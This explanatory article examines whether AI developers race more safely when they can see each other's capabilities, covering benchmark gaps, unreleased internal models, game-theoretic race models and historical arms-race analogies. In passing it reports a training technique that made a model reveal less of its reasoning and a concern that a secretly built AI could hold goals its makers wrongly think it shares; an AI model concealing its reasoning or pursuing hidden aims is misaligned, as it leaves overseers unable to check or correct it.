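# Transparency about rivals' AI capabilities and its effect on safety

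## What AI developers can see of each other's progress

A *frontier developer* is a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the most capable level. A handful of companies compete to build the most capable AI, and their governments watch them closely. The American companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind. All of them release some models and keep others private, so each has to guess its *relative position*, meaning how far it is ahead of or behind another developer.

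Researchers disagree about whether AI developers would compete more safely if they could estimate each other's progress more accurately. Testing a model, guarding it against theft and holding it back when something looks wrong all take time, and a developer's willingness to spend that time may depend on how advanced it thinks its rivals' models are.

### Four things a rival might learn

A developer may learn how capable a competitor's best system is, how the competitor built it, what the competitor plans to do next, and how safely the competitor runs its models. One kind of information often becomes public without the others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) described a capability, stating that the company's model Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without anyone guiding each step. Information about method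 came from the press. While the model was still forthcoming, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved its performance and also made it reveal less of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set out the company's intentions, including a plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Outsiders find it hardest to judge how safely a company is run. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is one of the few attempts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Two well-informed parties with much the same data could differ on that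 point, so a competitor without the data could not settle it.

The argument over transparency is mainly about knowledge of rivals' capabilities. Knowledge of their methods raises a separate problem, because a developer can copy a method as well as draw conclusions from it. Intentions and safety practices matter because they affect how a developer reacts to news of a rival's advance.

### Where the knowledge comes from

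AI developers learn most about each other's progress from model releases. A competitor can buy access to a new model on the day it goes on sale and run any test it likes, and independent groups publish their own results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on that scale, with a score of 174.

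Such scores let analysts express a lead in months. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI put the gap at 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

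These seemingly exact numbers cover only models on the market, and the tests behind them become less useful over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report from tests of public models that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A rival also cannot safely estimate progress between releases by extending the trend line. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic shared with selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity.

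Governments also test foreign models, but usually with no better access than a customer has, because they cannot compel a foreign company to show what it keeps in-house. Testing a model early can also lead people to underrate it. Epoch AI's data, for example, included an internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a snapshot saved during development) and a much stronger version from April.

Analysts can also count chips and data centres, which are hard to hide. Bogaart and her co-authors report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares set rough limits on what each side can train. They don't show how well a developer uses its chips, and the count can miss smuggled chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for October, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. New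 capacity doubles every nine months, so last year's estimate is a poor guide to this year's training runs.

Developers also learn about each other's progress through people. A researcher who changes employers has a good sense of what the old one had, but that knowledge goes out of date within months, and contracts limit what the researcher may say. Job advertisements also give hints, and part of Lambert's (2026) interview *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* covers what Chinese postings reveal about the companies behind them. Participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that news of an advance can get out through insiders leaking milestones and through a culture of boasting. Leaks and boasts spread news quickly, but they seldom include numbers, and the person talking often has a motive.

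Espionage could in principle fill every gap on this list, since a thief may take the model itself. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney call America's unreleased systems its greatest technological advantage and "a serious, overlooked vulnerability". But a spy's findings reach only one government or company, which has strong reason to keep them secret. Other competitors learn nothing, and the victim may not know what its rival has learned.

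Outside evaluators working inside AI companies are a newer source of information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who are to have access like an employee's. These evaluators know more about the companies' relative positions than any competitor does, but little of that knowledge reaches competitors. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, and any of them could have left the exercise without public notice. METR's later study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that the company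 removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it was taking out information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

### The gap between public and internal models

The *public–internal gap* is the difference between a developer's released models and the stronger ones it uses in-house. Because of it, a lead that looks well measured may be badly wrong. In months, the relation is simple:

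true lead = visible lead + leader's gap − follower's gap

Suppose a follower's released model trails the leader's by three months. If the leader has an in-house model five months ahead of its public one, and the follower has nothing in reserve, the leader's true lead is eight months. If instead the follower has the five-month reserve and the leader has none, the follower is two months ahead. Public tests measure the gap between released models, but outsiders have to guess the size of each developer's reserve.

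The gap between internal and released models dates back to at least GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Acharya and Delaney note that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and that it did not plan to release the model for months.

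The evidence for early 2026 points to a modest gap between internal and publicly documented models. URIBurner's machine-generated summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, reports METR's finding that none of the four companies' internal models was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented as of 19 May. If the summary is right, the internal lead in February and March was about three months at most. The lead over models the public could use may have been slightly larger, since a company can document a model without putting it on general sale.

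By November, more than two dozen sources had described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as "far more powerful" than the public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources also described a debate over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. None of this evidence measures the current gap between unreleased and public models in months, although the training figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 come closer to doing so.

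Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for disclosing so little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that protecting trade secrets sometimes requires limits on disclosure, but notes that outsiders know especially little about systems used internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes *unreleased* models from *internally deployed* ones, which do privileged work such as AI research but may also be on public sale. The unreleased models are the ones that make it hard for a rival to judge its relative position.

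### Why the gap matters more when models build models

Not knowing about a rival's unreleased model matters more once that model is helping to build its successor. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in a September 2026 post that Astra had probably been "our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available. He added that productivity had risen so much that the company moved some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the post and cites OpenAI's figure that, by mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a paper from January 2026, describes internal use as "upstream" of public releases because choices that outsiders cannot examine determine which products appear later and when.

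Faster research also widens the capability gap between unreleased and public models, even when the delay before release stays the same. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a model held back for three months is ahead by what used to be six months of progress, or by about four to nine months across the plausible range. The same calculation applies to the *observation lag*, the time between a rival's advance and the moment others can detect it.

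Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, also expects the delay before release to grow. Releasing a model means building filters against misuse, arranging secure access through cloud partners, dealing with lawyers, and training the model for tasks like slide design that its developer's researchers do not need. This work slows the next round of research, and Patel thinks the leading company will see less and less reason to release its models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that companies may also hesitate to release a model that speeds up AI research because their competitors could use it for the same purpose.

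But companies need revenue, which has so far kept them releasing models. Only 20 researchers in the interview study gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them in-house, and a fifth expected a public release.

### Racing with and without a view of the others

Theorists study this competition with simplified mathematical games. Many of these games assume a *safety–speed trade-off*, in which precautions lower the risk of disaster but also the chance of winning. The competitors are like two people roped together, running down an icy hill for a prize that goes to whoever arrives first. The faster they run, the more likely they are to slip, and if one falls, both do.

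How two AI developers race may depend on what they know about each other's capabilities. In the *no-information case*, neither knows its own capability or the other's. In the *private-information case*, each knows only its own. In the *public-information case*, both know both. *Closed development*, which means building AI without letting outsiders see how capable the unreleased systems are, puts companies closest to the private-information case. A release gives rivals a clearer view for a while, though it shows the company's capability as it was some months earlier.

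Two features of the contest affect how much a runner will risk. *Decisiveness* is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning. It is high if the judge at the bottom of the hill can spot a small lead, and low if the judge can barely tell who came first. *Enmity* is how much worse a competitor considers a rival's safe win than its own safe win. Two sisters may hardly care which of them takes the prize, but two people who expect the winner to use it against the loser will care a great deal and may accept a higher risk of falling.

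Researchers then solve the models for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be a bad outcome, with each competitor going faster than they would like because the other is. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment. Under some conditions, racing and slowing down are both equilibria of the same game.

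Theorists disagree about what happens when AI developers can see each other's progress. Some argue that competitors who know where they stand will cut more corners, because each knows how much a little extra speed could gain or save. Others argue that secrecy is more dangerous because it causes *misperception* (false beliefs about a rival's capability or intentions), which leads to needless *pursuit* (speeding up in response to a rival's supposed advance). They add that few developers will practise *restraint* (holding back, for safety's sake, what they could build or release) when they cannot check that others are doing the same. A third group argues that more knowledge can either increase or reduce safety, depending on how close the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth.

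## The case that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous

Much of the argument that AI developers would compete more safely if they knew less about each other goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short game theory paper. It models how much safety several teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI, and how that depends on what the teams know. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford issued it as a technical report, and *AI and Society* published it in 2016. According to the abstract, danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. The paper's formulas, which are simple enough to work through by hand, give a more mixed answer.

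### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, c, which is how fast it could go without precautions. The model draws each team's capability independently from between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI is switched on.

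A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

These payoffs give even a ruthless team a reason to take some precautions, since a win with s = 0 ends in certain disaster and is worth nothing. The notes to *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book about advanced AI, likewise point out that a team with no safety precautions would often do better to accept a smaller chance of winning something worth having.

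The parameter μ sets how much skill counts relative to risk-taking. At μ = 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the full skill gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. At μ = 4, it gains only a quarter of that gap, so a weak team can do little to compensate for its lack of skill.

### How much safety each team keeps

A team considering a small cut, ε, in its safety has to weigh a better chance of winning against a less valuable win. If it wins in place of a rival with the same safety level, it gets s instead of (1 − e)s, so it gains es by overtaking.

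In the no-information case nothing distinguishes one team from another, so all of them choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, which makes the expected gain ε × es/μ. The cost is ε/n, because one time in n the team would have won anyway and now does so with less safety. Gain and cost balance when

s = μ/(ne)

or at s = 1, if the formula gives more than 1.

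In the private-information case, each team can base its precautions on its own capability. Suppose every team sets its safety s to the same fraction k of its capability c, so that s = kc. Each team's score is then (1 − k)c, so the most capable team still wins. A team with capability c beats all its n − 1 rivals with probability (c/μ)^(n−1), so its expected loss from cutting safety by ε is ε(c/μ)^(n−1).

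The gain depends on how close together the scores are. Strong teams spend part of their advantage on safety, which leaves scores closer together than capabilities. A cut of ε now takes a team past any rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) above its own. Its chance of winning rises by ε(n − 1)c^(n−2)/((1 − k)μ^(n−1)), and each extra win is worth es, or ekc. When gain equals cost, the powers of c and μ cancel and leave ek(n − 1) = 1 − k. Solving for k gives

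s = c/(1 + e(n − 1))

again with a ceiling of 1. Armstrong and colleagues write the denominator as en − e + 1, which is the same quantity.

In the public-information case only the two most capable teams matter, and the lead is the difference between their capabilities. Suppose the leader has chosen a safety level s. The runner-up can overtake by setting its own safety just below s minus the lead. It then wins, and its payoff is just under s − lead. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays whenever s − lead is greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as saying that s is greater than lead/e. The leader therefore lowers its safety to

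s = lead/e

and stops there, because any further cut would add danger without protecting its win. If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe.

In a race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1/2, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the runner-up and losing would be worth 0.3, so it would overtake. If the leader drops to 0.4, overtaking is worth slightly less than 0.2 and losing is worth exactly 0.2. The runner-up no longer gains by overtaking, and the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

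The runner-up's choice of safety level keeps pressure on the leader. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a more general model that has this one as its limiting case. In that limit, the runner-up's safety is (1 − e) × lead/e. In the example that comes to 0.2, so the two scores tie and the leader wins. If the runner-up were any more careful, the leader could be more careful too and still win. At e = 1 the runner-up drops every precaution and still loses, and the leader's safety equals its lead.

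### What the formulas give for two teams and for five

Suppose there are two teams, μ = 1 and enmity is at its highest, e = 1. In the no-information case, both teams choose a safety level of s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 1/2. In the private-information case, each team chooses a safety level of c/2, half its capability. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. In the public-information case, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability, which averages 1/3, so the risk is again 2/3.

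Halving the enmity changes how the three cases rank by risk. In the no-information case, the formula gives s = 1, so the risk falls to zero. In the private-information case, each team chooses c/1.5, so the winner's safety averages 4/9 and the risk is 5/9. In the public-information case, the leader's safety is twice its lead. The lead exceeds 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the leader is then completely safe. The rest of the time the lead averages 2/9, so safety averages 4/9 and the risk is 5/9. The overall risk in this case is therefore 3/4 × 5/9 = 5/12.

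The table adds some further cases from the same formulas.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 5/9 (56%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1/12 (8%) | 11/48 (23%) |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 (80%) | 5/6 (83%) | 5/6 (83%) |
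| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/5 (60%) | 13/18 (72%) | 43/64 (67%) |

Teams are safest in every row when they know nothing, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds throughout their model. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that, with two teams, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of being behind, so it can't tell whether cutting corners would win it a race it would otherwise lose or spoil a win it would have had anyway. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take far fewer precautions. In the first row, a team with a capability of 0.2 keeps a safety level of only 0.1, and even the strongest possible team keeps only 1/2, the level every team would keep if it knew nothing.

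The abstract's claim about knowledge of *rivals* is harder to defend, because more information does not always mean more danger. From each column to the next, the risk rises in the third and fourth rows, but it stays level at μ = 1 with the highest enmity and falls when enmity is 1/2. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low. With two teams and an enmity of 1/2, public information is safer under the formulas whenever μ is below 5/3.

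The order changes because the danger comes from different situations. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner has to be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. When everyone's capability is public, a strong leader will also take risks if the runner-up is close behind, and the probability of a close race shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore more dangerous when skill matters much more than risk-taking, although the risk is then fairly low in both cases.

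The size of these effects matters for policy as well as their direction. With two teams, moving from private to public information raises the risk by at most 15 percentage points, and only at the highest enmity with μ at about 3.3. The same move can lower the risk by more than that, such as from 47% to 23% at μ = 1 and an enmity of 1/4. With five teams, μ = 1 and the highest enmity, information hardly affects the risk, because competition among so many teams lowers safety whatever they know.

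Armstrong and colleagues cautiously suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep it private otherwise. They added that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. They also recommended using joint projects to reduce enmity, and persuading teams to merge. In their model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does.

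### Whether the winner takes everything

In this model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its margin. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that draws on joint work with Nuño Sempere, argues that this sharp divide between winning and losing leads teams to cut safety. When two teams are almost level, the one behind can turn a certain loss into a certain win by cutting its precautions slightly. That gain outweighs the tiny extra risk of disaster, so each team keeps undercutting the other.

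Under the formula for public information, two teams that know they are exactly equal have a lead of zero, so s = 0 and disaster is certain at any enmity above zero. Even if each team considered the other's success 99% as good as its own, they would drive each other to drop every precaution. It is hard to believe that real organisations would do this over a difference they hardly cared about.

The post replaces the jump with a probability of winning that changes smoothly. It then derives a rule for when a team should move resources from safety to speed. The move is worthwhile only if the proportional fall in the team's chance of a safe outcome, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than the share of value the team expects to lose if its rival wins.

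Suppose two teams each have a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being safe if they win, and each values a rival's safe win at half its own. One team could cut a corner that raises its chance of winning to 51% and lowers its safety to 79%. In relative terms, its safety falls by 1.25% and its chance of winning rises by 2%. The ratio of the loss to the gain is 0.625, which is more than 0.5, the share of a safe win's value that the team would lose if its rival won safely instead, so it should keep its precautions. If the same cut raised its chance of winning from 50% to 100%, as it would in a winner-take-all race between evenly matched teams, it should make the cut.

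This also suggests another reason ignorance looked so safe. A team that doesn't know how capable its rivals are can't be sure that a small cut in safety will put it in front, so from its point of view, cutting safety raises its chance of winning gradually rather than in a sudden jump. According to the post, uncertainty about rivals has much the same effect as luck in deciding the winner. If luck already plays a large part, hiding capabilities adds less protection. A commenter who had summarised the post for a newsletter went further and argued that such jumps mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody can be sure who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. The commenter concluded that a little more information about rivals was probably not a problem.

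But a race can be dangerous even if the leader isn't certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues criticised that certainty as a strong assumption, and their model lets decisiveness, the degree to which a lead improves the chance of winning, vary. They too found public information riskier than private information when decisiveness and enmity are both high. If a small lead improves the chance of winning sharply enough, the effect is almost the same as if it guaranteed the win. How decisive a small lead is in AI probably depends on what the developers are racing towards. Several companies can sell good models at the same time, so a small lead in today's market is far from decisive. A small lead in automating AI research might matter much more if it allowed the leader to pull further ahead every month.

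### A single choice made in advance

Each team in the model also has a fixed capability and chooses its safety level once, whereas a real developer can change course as it learns more. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter pointed out that a company might invest far more in safety if its leaders came to believe that their current or upcoming work could threaten humanity's survival. A team that discovers how capable its own AI is may therefore become more careful, which the model rules out. The commenter directed this objection specifically at the claim about a team's knowledge of itself, and learning that a rival is close gives a developer no such warning about its own work.

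Armstrong and colleagues recognised that teams might adjust their safety over time instead of choosing it once. They suggested that teams could reach the same result by repeatedly cutting safety a little in response to each other, until none gains by going further. The single choice is therefore a reasonable simplification if teams only ever react by cutting safety, but a poor one if a team might slow down when it sees a rival slow down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note that questions about observing rivals and coordinating with them over time do not arise in a static race like this one. The effect of secrecy may reverse once firms can respond to each other. In their later model, where firms can adjust their speed, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

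The teams also can't make agreements, though knowledge of rivals might help them do so. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the original game. Every firm promises to give a set share of its enormous profits to good causes if it wins. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the pledge works like a reduction in enmity.

The earlier leader had a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1/2 and a safety level of 0.4. Suppose that each firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents. By Bova and colleagues' formula, a pledge to donate about 71% of the profits would allow the leader to be completely safe. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.40 to 0.71, and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.57, so both would want to sign.

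The smallest pledge that works depends on the size of the lead, so firms have to know the lead before they can choose that pledge. Bova and colleagues find that firms that know each other's capabilities often have a stronger reason to join than firms that know nothing, although the opposite can hold when enmity is high. Knowing rivals' capabilities can therefore make a race easier to escape, even though it makes an unregulated race more dangerous. But the pledge depends on the winner keeping its promise, and a company that had just built the world's most powerful technology might be able to ignore the courts.

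### Precautions that cost no speed

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage also criticized the model's trade-off between safety and speed. In his comments for *Superintelligence 28*, he wrote that the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and was mainly useful for testing assumptions and inspiring richer models. He doubted that capability and safety were as separate in practice as the model assumes. Customers might reward companies that behave responsibly, and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. If precautions don't slow a developer down, learning that a rival is close gives it no reason to skip them.

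Brundage's argument works best for the kind of safety that customers notice. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice is a worse product, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. Customers are much less likely to notice whether a company spent an extra month testing a model that only its own researchers use. Such precautions take time, and a company that hears that a rival is close behind may still be tempted to skip them.

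### Not knowing one's own capability

The lowest risks in the table all come from teams that don't know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues admitted that this might seem unusual, but thought it close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what money and talent they had but not how hard it would be to build a powerful AI or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the private-information case more realistic. They regard the no-information case as a lower bound on what a competitor might know, since real competitors are likely to have at least some idea of how to build the technology.

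A frontier developer in 2026 knows far more about itself than the teams in the no-information case do. It can test its unreleased model on the same benchmarks as its rivals' public ones and measure how much the model speeds up its own research. Some uncertainty remains, because a company can't infer from a good score how far it is from the finish or whether its approach will get there first. But it can't go back to not knowing what its own models can do, even by keeping secrets from its rivals. A developer deciding whether to publish what its unreleased models can do is therefore choosing between private and public information. In the race model, which of these is safer depends on enmity between the teams and on how much skill counts.

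## The case that secrecy makes a race more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team that can't see its rivals doesn't systematically misjudge them, because it knows how likely each level of capability is. Critics of closed development think a real developer that can't see its rival may instead prepare as if its worst guess were true, and speed up unnecessarily.

### How a hidden rival speeds up a race

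The argument comes from the study of arms races. A government that can't see what its rival is building prepares for the worst case it finds plausible, because underestimating an enemy could be fatal, whereas overestimating one mostly wastes money. The rival sees these preparations, takes them for a threat and responds with its own. The first government concludes that it was right to worry, and both sides speed up.

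Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, said in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) that the United States had to be conservative in estimating both what an aggressor could do and what it meant to do. Security, he added, "depends upon assuming a worst plausible case".

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explained why such caution alarms others. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. This problem is called the *security dilemma*. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on Jervis's work, describes how it can lead states with compatible goals to compete or even go to war. Jervis had already argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume their rivals know it too. They therefore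 take a rival's arming as a sign of aggression, when the rival may only be afraid.

Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder when defence was easier than attack, and when states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI developers have trouble making that distinction, because a model that finds security flaws can help its owner repair them or exploit them. Jervis also thought cooperation was more likely when each side expected it from the other, but it is hard for developers to form that expectation when they can't monitor each other.

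Two equal competitors that plan for the worst case can both act as though they were behind. Suppose two companies' public models are equally good, and each company has an in-house model four months ahead of its public one. Each knows its own gap but thinks the other's could be as large as nine months. Each then plans as though it were five months behind.

Secrecy can also make competitors overconfident. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They expect governments to disagree about how AI changes the balance of power, and warn that two states might go to war because each thinks it has a good chance of winning. This danger is separate from the spiral that Jervis described, which arises only when a state overestimates its rival.

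### Talk of a race

A false belief about a rival can do harm even if the rival isn't racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, therefore considered the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. These risks included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

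Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further and concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this judgement and add that China might feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's later research with several co-authors, describes technology companies pushing the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

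Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it were racing to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They acknowledge that this evidence is limited to what is public, and a well-hidden Chinese project would look the same from outside. That makes it hard to refute someone who insists that China is racing, particularly if the person has access to intelligence that the audience can't check.

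The EA Forum's *AI race*, a reference page on a discussion site, warns that teams may adopt a culture of secrecy if they learn that ignorance is safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model. That secrecy could prevent them from building trust.

### Training the most powerful AI in secret

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued against closed development in his essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the delay to grow as AGI approached, because company leaders would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and competitors racing harder to catch up.

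Kokotajlo mainly worries that too few people would check an AI system built in secret. Only a few dozen would be responsible for making sure that it could be trusted, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Bringing in outside experts would risk leaks. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had to work out among themselves whether a test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists could calculate the risk from physical laws, but AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will acquire in training.

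He calls the arrangement "a recipe for utter catastrophe". He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI that does not share its makers' aims, although the people in charge believe it does. If they were right about the AI, they would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after deciding that "the rivals will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing, whatever they tell the public. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

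The comparison is weaker for companies in the same country. They don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so an American competitor could learn something new from a public announcement. Kokotajlo's premise is also in tension with the argument about worst-case planning, because a false alarm can't speed up developers who are already going as fast as they can. His case against secrecy therefore depends mostly on the value of outside scrutiny, and would hold even if no developer ever misjudged a rival.

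Kokotajlo proposes partial disclosure. Once a model reached a certain score, its developer would post its best internal results on all the important measures and keep an up-to-date argument for the system's safety open to public criticism. At least ten thousand outside researchers would have monitored access to the models in internal use, while the trained parameters would stay secret. Kokotajlo admits that this would give some bad actors information sooner, and says he isn't confident in the details.

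### The German bomb

Fear of a hidden rival helped start the Manhattan Project. German chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom, in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The letter added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

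This fear was reasonable in 1939, but in 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and left their physicists with a modest programme to build a reactor. That same year the US Army took charge of the American work and began turning it into an industry, which employed about 125,000 people by mid-1944. By then Germany had largely dropped out of the race, but the Americans had no reliable way of knowing it.

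In November 1944, the Alsos mission, an Allied team that followed the advancing armies to look for German nuclear research, reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, explained in his book *Alsos* (1947) that the papers showed Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. German physicists had not even produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had achieved in Chicago two years earlier.

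The discovery changed little. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, left around the end of 1944 because the reason for his work was gone. He later recalled that colleagues who stayed gave other reasons for continuing, such as curiosity about whether the bomb would work and the hope of saving American lives in the war against Japan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder than after Germany surrendered. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August.

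Secrecy inside the project may partly explain this, since few people saw the findings from Strasbourg and could act on them. But everyone at Los Alamos knew of the German surrender in May, and the work went on. Ignorance of Germany's progress had helped start the race, but accurate knowledge came too late to stop it, because by then the project had money, momentum and another enemy, Japan.

### The missile gap

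The best-documented false alarm about a rival's technology is the "missile gap". Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union led in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, compares the American forecasts with the number of launchers that later analysis showed the Soviet Union had.

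| Date | Main forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Main forecast, June 1961 | Actual Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, and earlier forecasts were even less accurate. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Air Force intelligence predicted in late 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs in 1960, but it had two by the end of that year.

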